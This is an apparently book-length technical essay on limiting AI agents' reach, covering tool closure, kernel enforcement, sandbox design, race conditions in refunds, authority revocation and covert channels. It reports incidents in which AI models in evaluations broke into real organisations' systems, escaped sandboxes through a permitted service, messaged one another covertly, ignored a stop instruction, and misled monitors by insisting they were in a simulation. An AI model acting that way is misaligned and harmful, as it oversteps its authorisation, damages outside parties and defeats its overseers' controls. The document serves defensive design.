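How much deleting tools from an agent's list limits the agent depends on what the remaining tools can do. Takashita (2026) tested this in *Reachability, Not Observation* by asking the commercial coding agent that helped prepare the paper to list every tool it had in one session and sort them by effect into ten classes.

The agent had 143 tools. It could see 43 of them at the start and could load the other 100 only through a search function. The 43 visible tools already reached all ten classes of effect, although Takashita had expected the hidden tools to add new ones. One of the visible tools, a shell that runs any command, reached five classes by itself.

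Takashita then took each class in turn, removed every tool with that effect apart from the shell, and checked whether the agent could still produce the effect:

| Still reachable through the shell | No longer reachable |
|---|---|
| writing files | changing an outside service |
| starting processes | publishing something |
| reaching the network | contacting a person |
| changing the code repository | starting another agent |
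| reading secrets stored in the environment | acting at a future time |

The shell could not produce the effects in the right-hand column because nobody had given it the necessary credentials, so the column doesn't show that removing tools by name works. Removing only the shell didn't help much, since another tool was still available for nine of the ten classes.

The inventory covers one session in one product, and the agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions. It also leaves out the product's permission system, which can block individual calls. The inventory is therefore one example of how a tool list can mislead, and the figure of five in ten may not hold for other agents.

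The remedy is to compute everything the agent can reach through chains of function calls and require that every effect among these appears on a declared list. Takashita had already built such a check for a trading application in which an AI component must never place orders. The application's earlier safety test searched one source file for forbidden words. The new check follows every chain of function calls from the points where the AI component starts, and fails if a chain ends in a dangerous function the component isn't permitted to use. It also won't run if the code contains a destination missing from the permission list.

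Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application. The word search caught two of them and the new check caught all eight. Most of the holes the word search missed were indirect, such as calling a forbidden function under another name or through a helper. Takashita wrote the application, the check and the holes, so someone else might find holes that the check misses.

The check did miss some functions on a second program, a note-taking application. When Takashita first ran it there, it reported three functions that could reach something dangerous, but there were 11, because it didn't follow two features of the programming language that the trading application never used. A computed closure can therefore be too small, and a designer shouldn't treat it as an upper bound on reach until people have tested it on the system in question.

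### Effects that outlast the session

An agent's reach extends beyond the end of its session. In Takashita's inventory, six of the ten classes, including saved code, sent messages and scheduled future sessions, leave something behind after the agent's working memory is cleared. Removing the six named network tools would eliminate none of these classes. In the shop, a note that the agent leaves on C7's ticket can influence another agent next week, so the calculation of reach should include writing the note.

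An agent that can start copies of itself multiplies its reach. Suppose each agent tries to start b others and a reviewer approves each attempt with probability p. Each agent then has bp successors on average. If bp is at most 1, the population eventually dies out. If bp is above 1, the population may grow without limit, even if the reviewer refuses most requests. With b = 8, the threshold is an approval rate of 12.5%. Takashita simulated an approval rate of 13.8%, and about 21% of the populations reached 100,000 agents.

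A cap on the total number of agents works at any approval rate. The calculation assumes that approvals are independent, which is unrealistic for a reviewer who remembers earlier requests. But it shows why an organization that lets agents delegate needs to limit the whole tree of agents as well as check each request.

### Actions below the tool call

An agent with a shell can also bypass a check on tool calls accidentally. Suppose a rule forbids committing code before running the tests. The agent writes a script that builds the project and commits the result, and later runs the script. The mediator checks only the request to run a file called "build", which the rule doesn't forbid, so it allows the request and the script commits the code without running the tests.

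ActPlane moves the check into the kernel, which every such action eventually reaches. A privileged program loads the rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. The kernel attaches labels to processes and files. A process that reads a file of secrets receives a label, which spreads to any program the process starts and any file it writes. When a labelled process tries something a rule forbids, such as connecting to an outside address, the kernel can block the attempt, kill the process or just send the agent a warning. Labels are never removed, so the agent can't lose them by splitting the work into several steps.

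Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules from real software projects. A coding agent produced two action sequences that obeyed each rule and three that broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked innocent. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three ways of checking tool calls detected between 34% and 40%: a language model that judged each call, a search for forbidden patterns, and a system that tracked data from one tool call to the next. These three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost none of the violations inside innocent-looking files.

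Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that were too narrow. A language model had translated the rules from the projects' plain-English instructions. After one round of corrections, the detection rate rose to 94.7%, but the researchers based the corrections on the violations ActPlane had missed, so the higher figure doesn't predict how well ActPlane would detect new violations. Other rules were too broad, and 18 of the 76 lawful sequences ended in an error, usually because ActPlane blocked something it should have allowed. ActPlane slowed the test workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%.

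Even in the kernel, a rule about a name is weaker than a rule about an effect. A rule that forbids the program "git" from committing does not apply to a different program that does the same thing, although the kernel can still check the files and connections that the other program uses. ActPlane doesn't examine the contents of files, so it couldn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $60 one either. It covers the paths around the mediator, but the mediator still has to check the refund.

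The same researchers examined why general-purpose sandboxes depend so heavily on details of the task. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular projects give to coding agents. Software that monitors the system could in principle check 83% of these rules, but only about a quarter of the checkable ones named the exact commands and files involved. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies the test command.

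Zheng and colleagues let the agent fill in such details, because it has already read the project. They note that rules loaded before the agent starts hold even if an attacker controls the agent, but rules the agent later writes for itself only help an honest agent avoid mistakes.

### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how this requirement can go unmet. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems.

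In the evaluations, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an evaluation partner, the machines Irregular provided were connected to the internet, and the models could reach it without breaking out of anything. Neither company noticed until the review.

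In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a reliable failure rate. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found nothing else as serious. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

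Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it said that they attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September it thought that their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued much as before when the signs of a real network were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

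Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was a legitimate target because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A correct description of the task would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 and made less difference with Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that cutting off the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

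Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices, and follows them itself:

- The evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
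- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Evaluators confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is closed.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope.
- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the model goes outside that scope.

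The monitor can also be misled. Anthropic ran some newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the old transcripts. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, a news-agency report from October 2026, describes further cases in evaluations that did allow internet access. Anthropic considers them much less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although it had been instructed to stop before submitting. A network rule that allows access to the website also allows the form to be submitted, so the instruction was the only restriction on submitting it. Anthropic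 has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

### A permitted service with a longer reach

Unlike the sandboxes in Anthropic's evaluations, OpenAI's did block direct internet access. But they let agents get software packages from an internal service that could connect to the internet to download them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation went on to break into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

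The list of permitted destinations was short and looked safe. A check of each rule on its own would have approved it, because the sandbox could reach the package service and the package service needed the internet. The danger appears only when the closure includes both links. The service could store files as well as supply them, which connected agents that were supposed to work separately.

Early in July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked one known route through the service and rebuilt the service. Within days, agents found other routes. Blocking one route doesn't change what an agent can reach if another route leads to the same place.

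OpenAI's technical report sets out a plan to harden its research infrastructure. The parts that concern reach are these:

- High-risk programs may have no internet access, direct or through another service. If they need online material, they have to use a cached copy.
- High-risk code must run in virtual machines.
- One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and an independent set surrounds the whole cluster of machines, so that one failure doesn't open a path.
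- Programs and compromised services can't change their own network boundaries.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.
- OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the environment to test whether the boundaries hold.

Repeated tests are needed because production systems change quickly. Several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap that none of them would have opened alone. OpenAI was still carrying out parts of the plan when it published the report, which gives no results for the finished design.

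Both companies were running models with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking, so we can't infer much from these incidents about how often a support agent would attack anything. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a test version of the evaluation when they ran with the software and instructions of its ChatGPT product. These measures, which include a better prompt, make an attack much less likely but don't rule it out.

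One finding does apply to ordinary work. Agents that couldn't finish a task by the intended route looked for another. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A customer who demands a refund for O2 also gives the support agent an impossible task, so the shop should add an action that passes the ticket to a person. This gives the agent a legitimate way to stop and less reason to test its boundaries.

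### Generating the description from the live configuration

In Anthropic's case, the prompt described the network that the two companies had planned, and the models worked on the one that existed. The two can drift apart whenever a person writes the description by hand. A trusted program should instead generate what it tells the agent about its surroundings from the live configuration, and check the text against the machine before the agent starts. The shop could do this in four steps:

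1. Staff list the permitted folders, destinations and credentials in one configuration file.
2. A program builds the sandbox from this file.
3. A test program runs inside the finished sandbox. It confirms that the mediator answers, and that the order database, the refund service and a sample of outside addresses do not.
4. If the results match the file, the program writes the agent's description from them. If they don't, the agent does not start.

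The third step is essential. A description generated from the file alone would have repeated Anthropic's error, because everybody intended the machines to be offline. The test has to run in the sandbox the agent will use, and it has to run again whenever the configuration changes.

Such a test would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but OpenAI's sandbox would have passed it, because direct connections from it did fail. To find a path through a permitted service, the shop has to compute the closure, including what each service can contact and store. Even then, an unknown flaw can add an unlisted link, which is a good reason to have two independent network layers and permit as few services as possible.

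Anthropic now recommends wording the description as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the block fails, whereas the statement becomes false and may lead a model to explain away what it finds. The instruction should also make clear that being able to reach a system doesn't necessarily mean the agent may use it, since Opus 4.7 treated reachable systems as permitted. For the shop, the text might read: "Act only through the listed tools. If any other system responds to you, stop and report it."

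A description can also err by promising something that doesn't work. OpenAI found that, during training, models probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. If the refund service is down, the shop should take "refund O1" off the menu or explain the outage, so that the agent doesn't look for another way to pay C7.

Error messages are part of the description too. Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane with and without an explanation of the broken rule, and it detected about the same share of violations either way. The agent then complied in 97.7% of the detected cases when it received an explanation, compared with 31.4% when it received only a refusal. The mediator can generate these explanations from the rule that caused the refusal, though the earlier caution about revealing facts that the view hides still applies.

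The people who run the system need an accurate description as much as the agent does. According to the safety document for Takashita's trading application, the AI component never bought anything without approval. When Takashita mapped the code, he found that one component did buy without approval, though only in a practice account and by design. The old safety test had a similar fault. It searched for a function called "place_order", which wasn't in the program, and no list included the two functions that actually placed and sold orders.

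## Keeping the environment correct while the state changes

A derived environment describes only the version of the state that the program computed it from. At version 17, the pool holds $60. The program offers agent A, which handles C7's ticket, the option to refund $40 on O1, and offers agent B the option to refund $40 on O5120, another customer's delivered order. Each offer is correct on its own, but if the shop honours both, it overspends the pool by $20.

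Checking each refund again at commit prevents this:

| Event | Version | Pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive their action sets | 17 | $60 | each can propose a $40 refund |
| A's proposal reaches the mediator | 17, then 18 | $60, then $20 | the refund commits |
| B's proposal reaches the mediator | 18 | $20 | the mediator refuses, since $40 exceeds $20 |
| The program recomputes B's action set | 18 | $20 | "refund O5120" disappears |

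### Write skew and the gap between check and use

Sterling calls this kind of error write skew, a term from database research. Two transactions read the same data and each finds that a rule holds. They then change different records, and their combined changes break the rule. Sterling stresses that neither transaction could have broken the rule alone.

The shop has write skew in this strict sense if it calculates the pool's balance from the list of refunds. A then changes only O1, B changes only O5120, and neither overwrites the other's change. If the balance is instead a single stored number, the shop can have a different error, called a lost update. Both refunds read a balance of $60 and write back $20, so the record shows $20 left although the shop has paid out $80.

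Both errors arise in the gap between time of check and time of use, when something changes after a program checks a condition but before it acts. This can also happen with only one agent, for example if an employee refunds O1 by hand while the agent is composing its proposal. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the problem in language-model agents and proposes three defences: rewriting the user's prompt, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and combining such a pair into one tool. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Most of the flaws remain, which is a good reason to put the check in the mediator instead of relying on the agent's plan.

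### Four ways to close the gap

The shop could lock the pool before A reads it, so B has to wait. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before the read when a wasted model call is a greater loss than the work lost by turning an agent away. But if A holds the lock while C7 looks for a photo of the broken item, no other agent can issue a refund. A lock that covers only the mediator's own check and write lasts about a millisecond.

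With version checks, agents don't have to wait for each other. The mediator compares the version that the agent worked from with the current one and makes the agent try again if they differ. *S-Bus* (2026) notes that web servers have offered this kind of check since 1999. Retries use extra model calls, and the version number has to cover the right data. If every order had its own number, A's refund of O1 would leave O5120's number unchanged, and B's refund would pass. A single number for the whole state catches the conflict but also changes whenever a courier delivers any parcel. *S-Bus* uses a scope between these two, working out what each agent has read by checking a log of what the system delivered to it.

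Reservations set the money aside at the time of the offer. The program then computes action sets from

available = balance − sum of reservations

Once A reserves $40 of the $60, only $20 is available and B never receives an offer. But A may decide against a refund after B has turned a customer away, so reservations need an expiry time. Making a reservation also changes the state, so it needs its own check at commit. Otherwise, A and B could both reserve $40 from the same $60.

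Finally, the mediator can decide and execute in one step. In a database, this can be a single instruction:

```
update pool set balance = balance - 40
where balance >= 40
```

The database tests the condition and subtracts the money in one step. When B's instruction runs, only $20 is left, so it changes nothing. The mediator puts the change to the order in the same transaction, so that both happen or neither does. Agentic Redux gets the same result by deciding on proposals one at a time. B may still waste its work, and every fact the rule needs has to be in the same database.

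A transaction alone may not be enough if the balance is a sum over many refunds. *TOKI* (2026), a paper on agent memory, tested write skew with two simultaneous writers on PostgreSQL, a common database. Write skew occurred in every run under the default setting, "read committed", and under the stricter "repeatable read". Only the strictest setting, "serializable", prevented it, by cancelling one of the two writers.

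### What the checks cost

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several of these checks on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. Their test, ShiftGuard, changes the state just before the write. Some changes make the action wrong, as when a data snapshot fails validation before the agent promotes it. Others are harmless, such as an update to an audit field. The researchers ran 3,520 scripted trials of each method on PostgreSQL and timed the changes to fall at the worst moment:

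| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version of the whole state | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version of the record | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| The action's conditions, tested as part of the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
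| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Permission from another service, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 0.32 ms |

Checking the action's conditions as part of the write worked best because it ignored irrelevant changes. In the failed trials in the last row, someone withdrew permission after the service granted it but before the write.

The forced timing makes a separate check look worse than it usually is. In another experiment, 16 programs changed records at random moments while agents paused for 0.3 seconds to simulate thinking. When few of the changes were harmless, writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. A separate check just before the write reduced unsafe writes to at most 0.2% in every setting, so most of the danger came from changes made while the agent was thinking. But the separate check was no faster than testing the conditions during the write, so the shop would gain nothing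 by accepting the remaining risk.

Version checks did badly when many changes were harmless. With 70% of changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts under the condition test, 33.5% under a check of the record's version and 3.5% under a check of the whole state's version. The shop's single version number would have the same weakness if the mediator refused every proposal made at an older version. When the number has changed, the mediator should instead test the refund's conditions again.

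The mediator also has to keep its own record of which version it showed the agent. When it used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the mediator used the number it had recorded.

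Testing conditions protects only against changes that the conditions mention. The researchers tried five dangers that their rules left out, and the condition test missed all five every time. The version checks caught three but missed two that changed other tables. In one of those two, a file gained a new user just before it was deleted. Adding a search for users stopped the deletion if the new user was already on record, but not if its entry was still being committed. Making both operations, deleting the file and adding a user, lock the file's row first worked in all 100 overlapping trials. In the shop, checking only O5120 would miss A's refund in the same way, so every refund has to lock or update the pool.

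After a refusal, what the software said affected how often the agent tried the same unsafe action again:

| What the agent received | Tried again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current state | 26.6% |
| "A precondition failed", with the current state | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

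For B, the most effective message would reveal the pool's balance.

These experiments used small open models, and the researchers fixed the mix of harmful and harmless changes. The rates therefore show how the methods compare, not how often a real shop would have conflicts.

### A theorem about deciding and acting in one step

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that a separate check can never give a complete guarantee. He calls a system "split" if it decides whether to allow an action in one step and carries it out in another. An "atomic" system does both in a single indivisible step. The theorem says that every split system has some sequence of events in which it carries out a forbidden action, while an atomic system has none. The proof constructs the sequence:

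1. The system checks an action in state s and records "allow."
2. An outside event changes the state to s*, in which the rules forbid the action.
3. The system carries out the action anyway, because it recorded "allow."

In an atomic system, the action happens either before the event, when the rules permit it, or afterward, when the check refuses it.

The theorem assumes that the system allows at least one action and that an outside event can make an action forbidden. It also assumes that the system can't prevent, delay or reorder outside events, that these events can occur between the check and the action, and that the check can't predict them. Fernandez states the first two assumptions separately, but the proof needs a single action, such as B's refund, that the rules allow at first and forbid after the event.

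Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful mainly for ruling out remedies that sound sufficient. More detailed rules, extra data or another check just before acting can shorten the gap, but none of them removes it. Locks and transactions remove it if they cover both the check and the action, and the system then counts as atomic. A transaction around the write alone isn't enough if a separate service granted the permission earlier.

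The theorem doesn't apply where nothing else can change the state, and it doesn't estimate how often a split system fails. Fernandez accepts that split systems can still be useful where occasional errors are tolerable. An atomic check also doesn't ensure that the rules are right, or detect a series of permitted actions that together do harm.

Human approval again lets the state change between the check and the payment. Suppose a manager approves B's refund while the pool holds $60, and A's refund then commits. The pool may no longer cover B's refund, so the mediator has to check it again in the same step as the payment.

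Sometimes the mediator can't test a condition, for example because the courier's system is down. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) adds a third outcome for this case. Besides executing or denying an action, the system can halt, look for the missing fact and try again. An agent that receives "halt" for O2 can tell C7 that the shop doesn't yet know whether the parcel has arrived, whereas a denial would suggest that it hasn't.

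### Withdrawing authority during a task

So far only the shop's records have changed, but an agent's own authority can change too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) describes how to withdraw or restore that authority while the agent is working. The agent's owner sets a ceiling on its authority, and within that limit ACCA applies the owner's policy to compute how much authority the current evidence justifies. Evidence counts only if it is valid (genuine and unexpired) and applicable to present conditions.

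Suppose the shop lets its agents issue refunds because their model passed a set of tests, and then switches to a new model. The test results are still valid for the old model, but they don't apply to the new one. Until the new model passes the tests, the shop's policy might let agents only draft refunds for an employee to approve.

A refund that the system authorized before the switch may still be waiting in a queue. ACCA deals with this through a counter called the authority epoch:

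new epoch = old epoch + 1, if the agent's authority has changed
new epoch = old epoch, otherwise

Each authorization records the epoch in which the system issued it, and the program that carries out the action rejects any from an earlier epoch. In the paper's example, the system authorizes a trading agent's order in epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. The order now needs a complete new authorization to go through, even though nobody edited the policy.

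One epoch covers everything an agent may do, so lowering the refund limit would also invalidate a harmless message waiting in the queue. For changes that concern only one action, such as a manager withdrawing approval for a single refund, ACCA proposes a second counter that can change while the epoch stays the same, though the prototype doesn't include it.

The prototype governs a trading agent, and its gateway rejected orders from old epochs before they reached a simulated broker. This shows the mechanism works in one program. With a real broker, the epoch could still change between the gateway's check and the trade. ACCA also can't withdraw authority in response to a change nobody has reported to it.

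### Approvals that no longer fit the facts

Bhadane and colleagues address the same problem for business approvals, which may wait for days. In one of their examples, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was proper when the agent gave it, but the larger claim needs senior review.

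Their controller separates the approval from the "allowance", the permission to carry out the action. The allowance lapses if any recorded input to the decision changes. It stays lapsed even if the estimate returns to $4,800, so the controller has to decide again.

The researchers prove a dispatch guarantee. Whenever an irreversible or externally binding action under the controller goes out, a current decision permits it. The proof needs four assumptions:

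- Every such action passes through the controller.
- Every relevant event, including the expiry of a deadline, enters the log before any later action that depends on it.
- Nobody alters the log, past decisions or old versions of the rules.
- Nothing enters the log between the final check and the dispatch.

The last assumption is Fernandez's atomic step. The second assumption may be the hardest to meet. If the new estimate is still in an employee's inbox, the controller can pay the old amount without violating the guarantee. The list of facts behind each decision must also be complete, because the controller won't react to changes in facts missing from the list.

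In the researchers' 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after the agent or a person had given them. The controller identified all 15, stopping 14 of the actions before dispatch and compensating for one that had already gone out. The comparison system was designed not to reconsider approvals, so it caught none. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the comparison system and one under the controller. The controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while the comparison system sent five. The researchers acknowledge that a simple check at dispatch would have caught many of the same changes, so the results don't show that the shop needs the full design.

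Five further cases tested whether it helps to track only the relevant facts. In these cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each allowance. A version of the controller that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily. The version that tracked only relevant facts made no new decisions and cancelled no allowances unnecessarily.

The guarantee ends at dispatch because the shop can't include the card company in its own database transaction. The shop can handle the payment in three steps:

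1. In one transaction, the mediator checks the refund, subtracts $40 from the pool and marks O1 "refund pending."
2. The payment software sends the request with a unique key.
3. If the card company confirms, the mediator marks O1 refunded. If it declines, the mediator returns the $40 to the pool.

The subtraction in the first step reserves the amount. If the confirmation gets lost, the software can send the request again with the same key, and a company that supports such keys will pay only once.

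### What recomputation cannot undo

A new action set can take away a refund, but a new view can't take away a fact that the agent has already read. If an agent's context began at version m, then by version n the agent may know everything in

O_i(s_m) ∪ O_i(s_{m+1}) ∪ ... ∪ O_i(s_n)

and anything it inferred from those facts. Narrowing the view now affects only the last term. Suppose the shop moves agent A from C7's ticket to another customer's. The new view contains none of C7's orders, but they are still in A's context, and A could mention them to the wrong person.

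Deleting the original message may not help either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a model receives only the last five messages of a conversation. The user's location appears in message 1, and message 4 uses it. When the model writes message 8, it can't see message 1, but message 8 still contains information about the location, which the model got from message 4.

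Long-term memory can bring back a withdrawn fact in a later session. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, 2026) loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, and tested them with nine models. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy could rank above its replacement in search results and lead agents to take an unsafe action. They built a guard that withholds revoked records before the agent receives them.

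*ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, extends this kind of protection to notes derived from a revoked source. Each page of memory has a counter that rises when its owner revokes or corrects the page. A note that draws on several pages stores their counters when it is created. If a stored counter is lower than the current one when the agent tries to use the note, the system detects that the note relies on revoked or outdated material. This check works even for copies that nobody could have found and deleted. ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside its backups, so restoring an old backup doesn't make a revoked note valid again.

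### When to start a fresh agent

The surest remedy is to stop the agent and start another with an empty context. The shop should do this when an agent moves to a different customer, when it loses the right to information it has already read, or when someone finds hostile instructions in its context. The shop doesn't need a new agent every time the state changes. After the refund of O1, A's context still shows that O1 was refundable, but A was allowed to see that, and the mediator will block a second refund. A can also keep running if it loses the authority to issue refunds but may still see C7's orders.

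A fresh agent may still inherit old memory. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of what agents retain after a deletion, each fresh session loads the agent's persistent memory. The shop therefore has to filter that memory to what the new agent may see, or leave it out. A trusted program should also write the handover summary from the current record, because a summary written by the old agent may contain facts that the shop wants to withdraw.

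*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing handovers by continuing the same history in three ways: a collaborator keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. After the collaborator loses access, the next handover should leave out the restricted material.

After starting again, the new agent has to reread the ticket and lacks any details of the conversation that the record doesn't contain. Starting again also can't undo what the old agent has already sent to a customer or written on another ticket.

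## What an agent can still learn through a correct view

The pool's balance never appears in agent B's view, but when A's refund commits and "refund O5120" disappears from B's action set, B can work out that the pool now holds less than $40. The rule and the mediator worked as the shop intended. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that unintended channels are typically side effects of trusted software working properly, so the shop can't close them by fixing bugs.

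### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer can block the program's access to everything else, but the program may still pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson sorted the ways out into three classes:

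- Storage channels use anything that the program can change and an outsider can inspect, including file locks. The program opens a file or leaves it closed, and the outsider learns one bit by trying to open the same file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. The program can hide data in the amount of its bill, for example, although a strict format for bills can cut this to a few bits or tens of bits.
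- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

Later writers also call tricks like the file lock covert channels.

An agent can send or receive information through such a channel. If a planted instruction takes control of A, A resembles Lampson's program and may try to send C7's details to someone else. B learned about the pool even though nobody was trying to tell it anything.

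Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He considered this quite impractical. Another rule, masking, lets the customer determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill from the seller's published terms, so the program couldn't use the amount to send a message.

### Noninterference

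Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise test for whether information flows from one group of users to another. Take any sequence of commands w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every w and every user u in the second group,

out_u(w) = out_u(purge(w))

Here out_u(w) is everything the system shows u after the commands in w. For an agent, this is its view, its action set and the replies to its calls. Let w consist of A's $40 refund. After w, B has no refund to offer, but if the shop deletes A's refund from the sequence, B can offer $40. B's outputs differ, so A interferes with B.

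The same idea applies to states. Write s ~_i t if s and t differ only in facts that agent i must not learn. Then

s ~_i t ⟹ O_i(s) = O_i(t) and A_i(s) = A_i(t)

and the two must stay equal after anything the agent does. Without that last requirement, the shop could show B the same menu whatever the balance, and B could still learn about the pool by proposing a refund and seeing whether the mediator accepts it.

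Nobody can test every sequence of commands. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents three conditions on single steps that are enough to guarantee noninterference. The designer chooses which states should look alike to agent i and then checks the following:

- Output consistency: states that look alike to agent i give it the same outputs.
- Step consistency: if two states look alike to agent i, they still look alike after the same action in both.
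- Local respect: when someone who must not influence agent i acts, the new state looks the same to agent i as the old one.

The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. Each action that purge deletes leaves the state looking the same to agent i, and each action that remains takes states that look the same to agent i to states that still do. The full and purged sequences therefore end in states that look the same to agent i, so it gets the same outputs from both.

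The shop fails this check. Suppose the designer treats two states as alike to B whenever B's ticket and its orders are the same in both. A's refund changes neither, so local respect holds. But B's action set is different when the pool holds $60 and when it holds $20, so output consistency fails. If the designer instead lets B tell different balances apart, output consistency holds, but A's refund violates local respect. No choice of look-alike states can satisfy both conditions, because what B may do depends on money that A can spend.

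Sterling's meta-agent couldn't solve this with another invariant, because an invariant applies to a single state, while noninterference is defined over two runs of the system. A log that shows A's refund followed by a shorter menu for B contains nothing improper. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that designers can't capture security properties of this kind just by outlawing certain behaviours.

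### How much a refund limit can carry

Under the shop's contract, B can either refund O5120 or not, so a single look at the menu carries at most one bit about the pool. The alternative contract, which caps each refund at the smaller of the price and the pool, gives away more. With this contract, A's refund lowers B's limit from $40 to $20, and B learns the pool's exact balance. A limit in whole dollars from 0 to 40 has 41 possible values, so one reading carries at most

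log₂(41) ≈ 5.4 bits

If an attacker controls A, A could use B's limit to send a message. With $60 in the pool, A can refund any whole number of dollars up to $40 on O1. The first $20 doesn't affect B's limit, and each further dollar lowers it by $1. A can produce 21 different limits, enough to send about 4.4 bits. Lowering B's limit costs the shop money, and other agents' refunds add noise. But Lampson warned, in discussing the load on a shared computer, that a sender with a suitable code can reliably get a message through a noisy channel as long as the sender has some effect on it, however small.

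The shop can reduce what the menu carries, at a price:

| What B sees for O5120 | Possible values | Most that one reading can carry | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller of $40 and the pool | 41 | 5.4 bits | B can learn the exact balance |
| the same, rounded down to a multiple of $20 | 3 | 1.6 bits | with $39 in the pool, B can offer only $20 |
| a $40 refund or nothing | 2 | 1 bit | with $39 in the pool, B can offer nothing |
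| a fixed reservation of $30 for each ticket | 1 | 0 bits | B can't complete a $40 refund |

The fixed reservation removes the signal because A's spending comes out of A's own $30 and never affects B. It works like Lampson's masking, since the shop sets the amount before either agent acts. But neither agent can complete its $40 refund without a person, whereas the shared pool could have paid for one of the two refunds.

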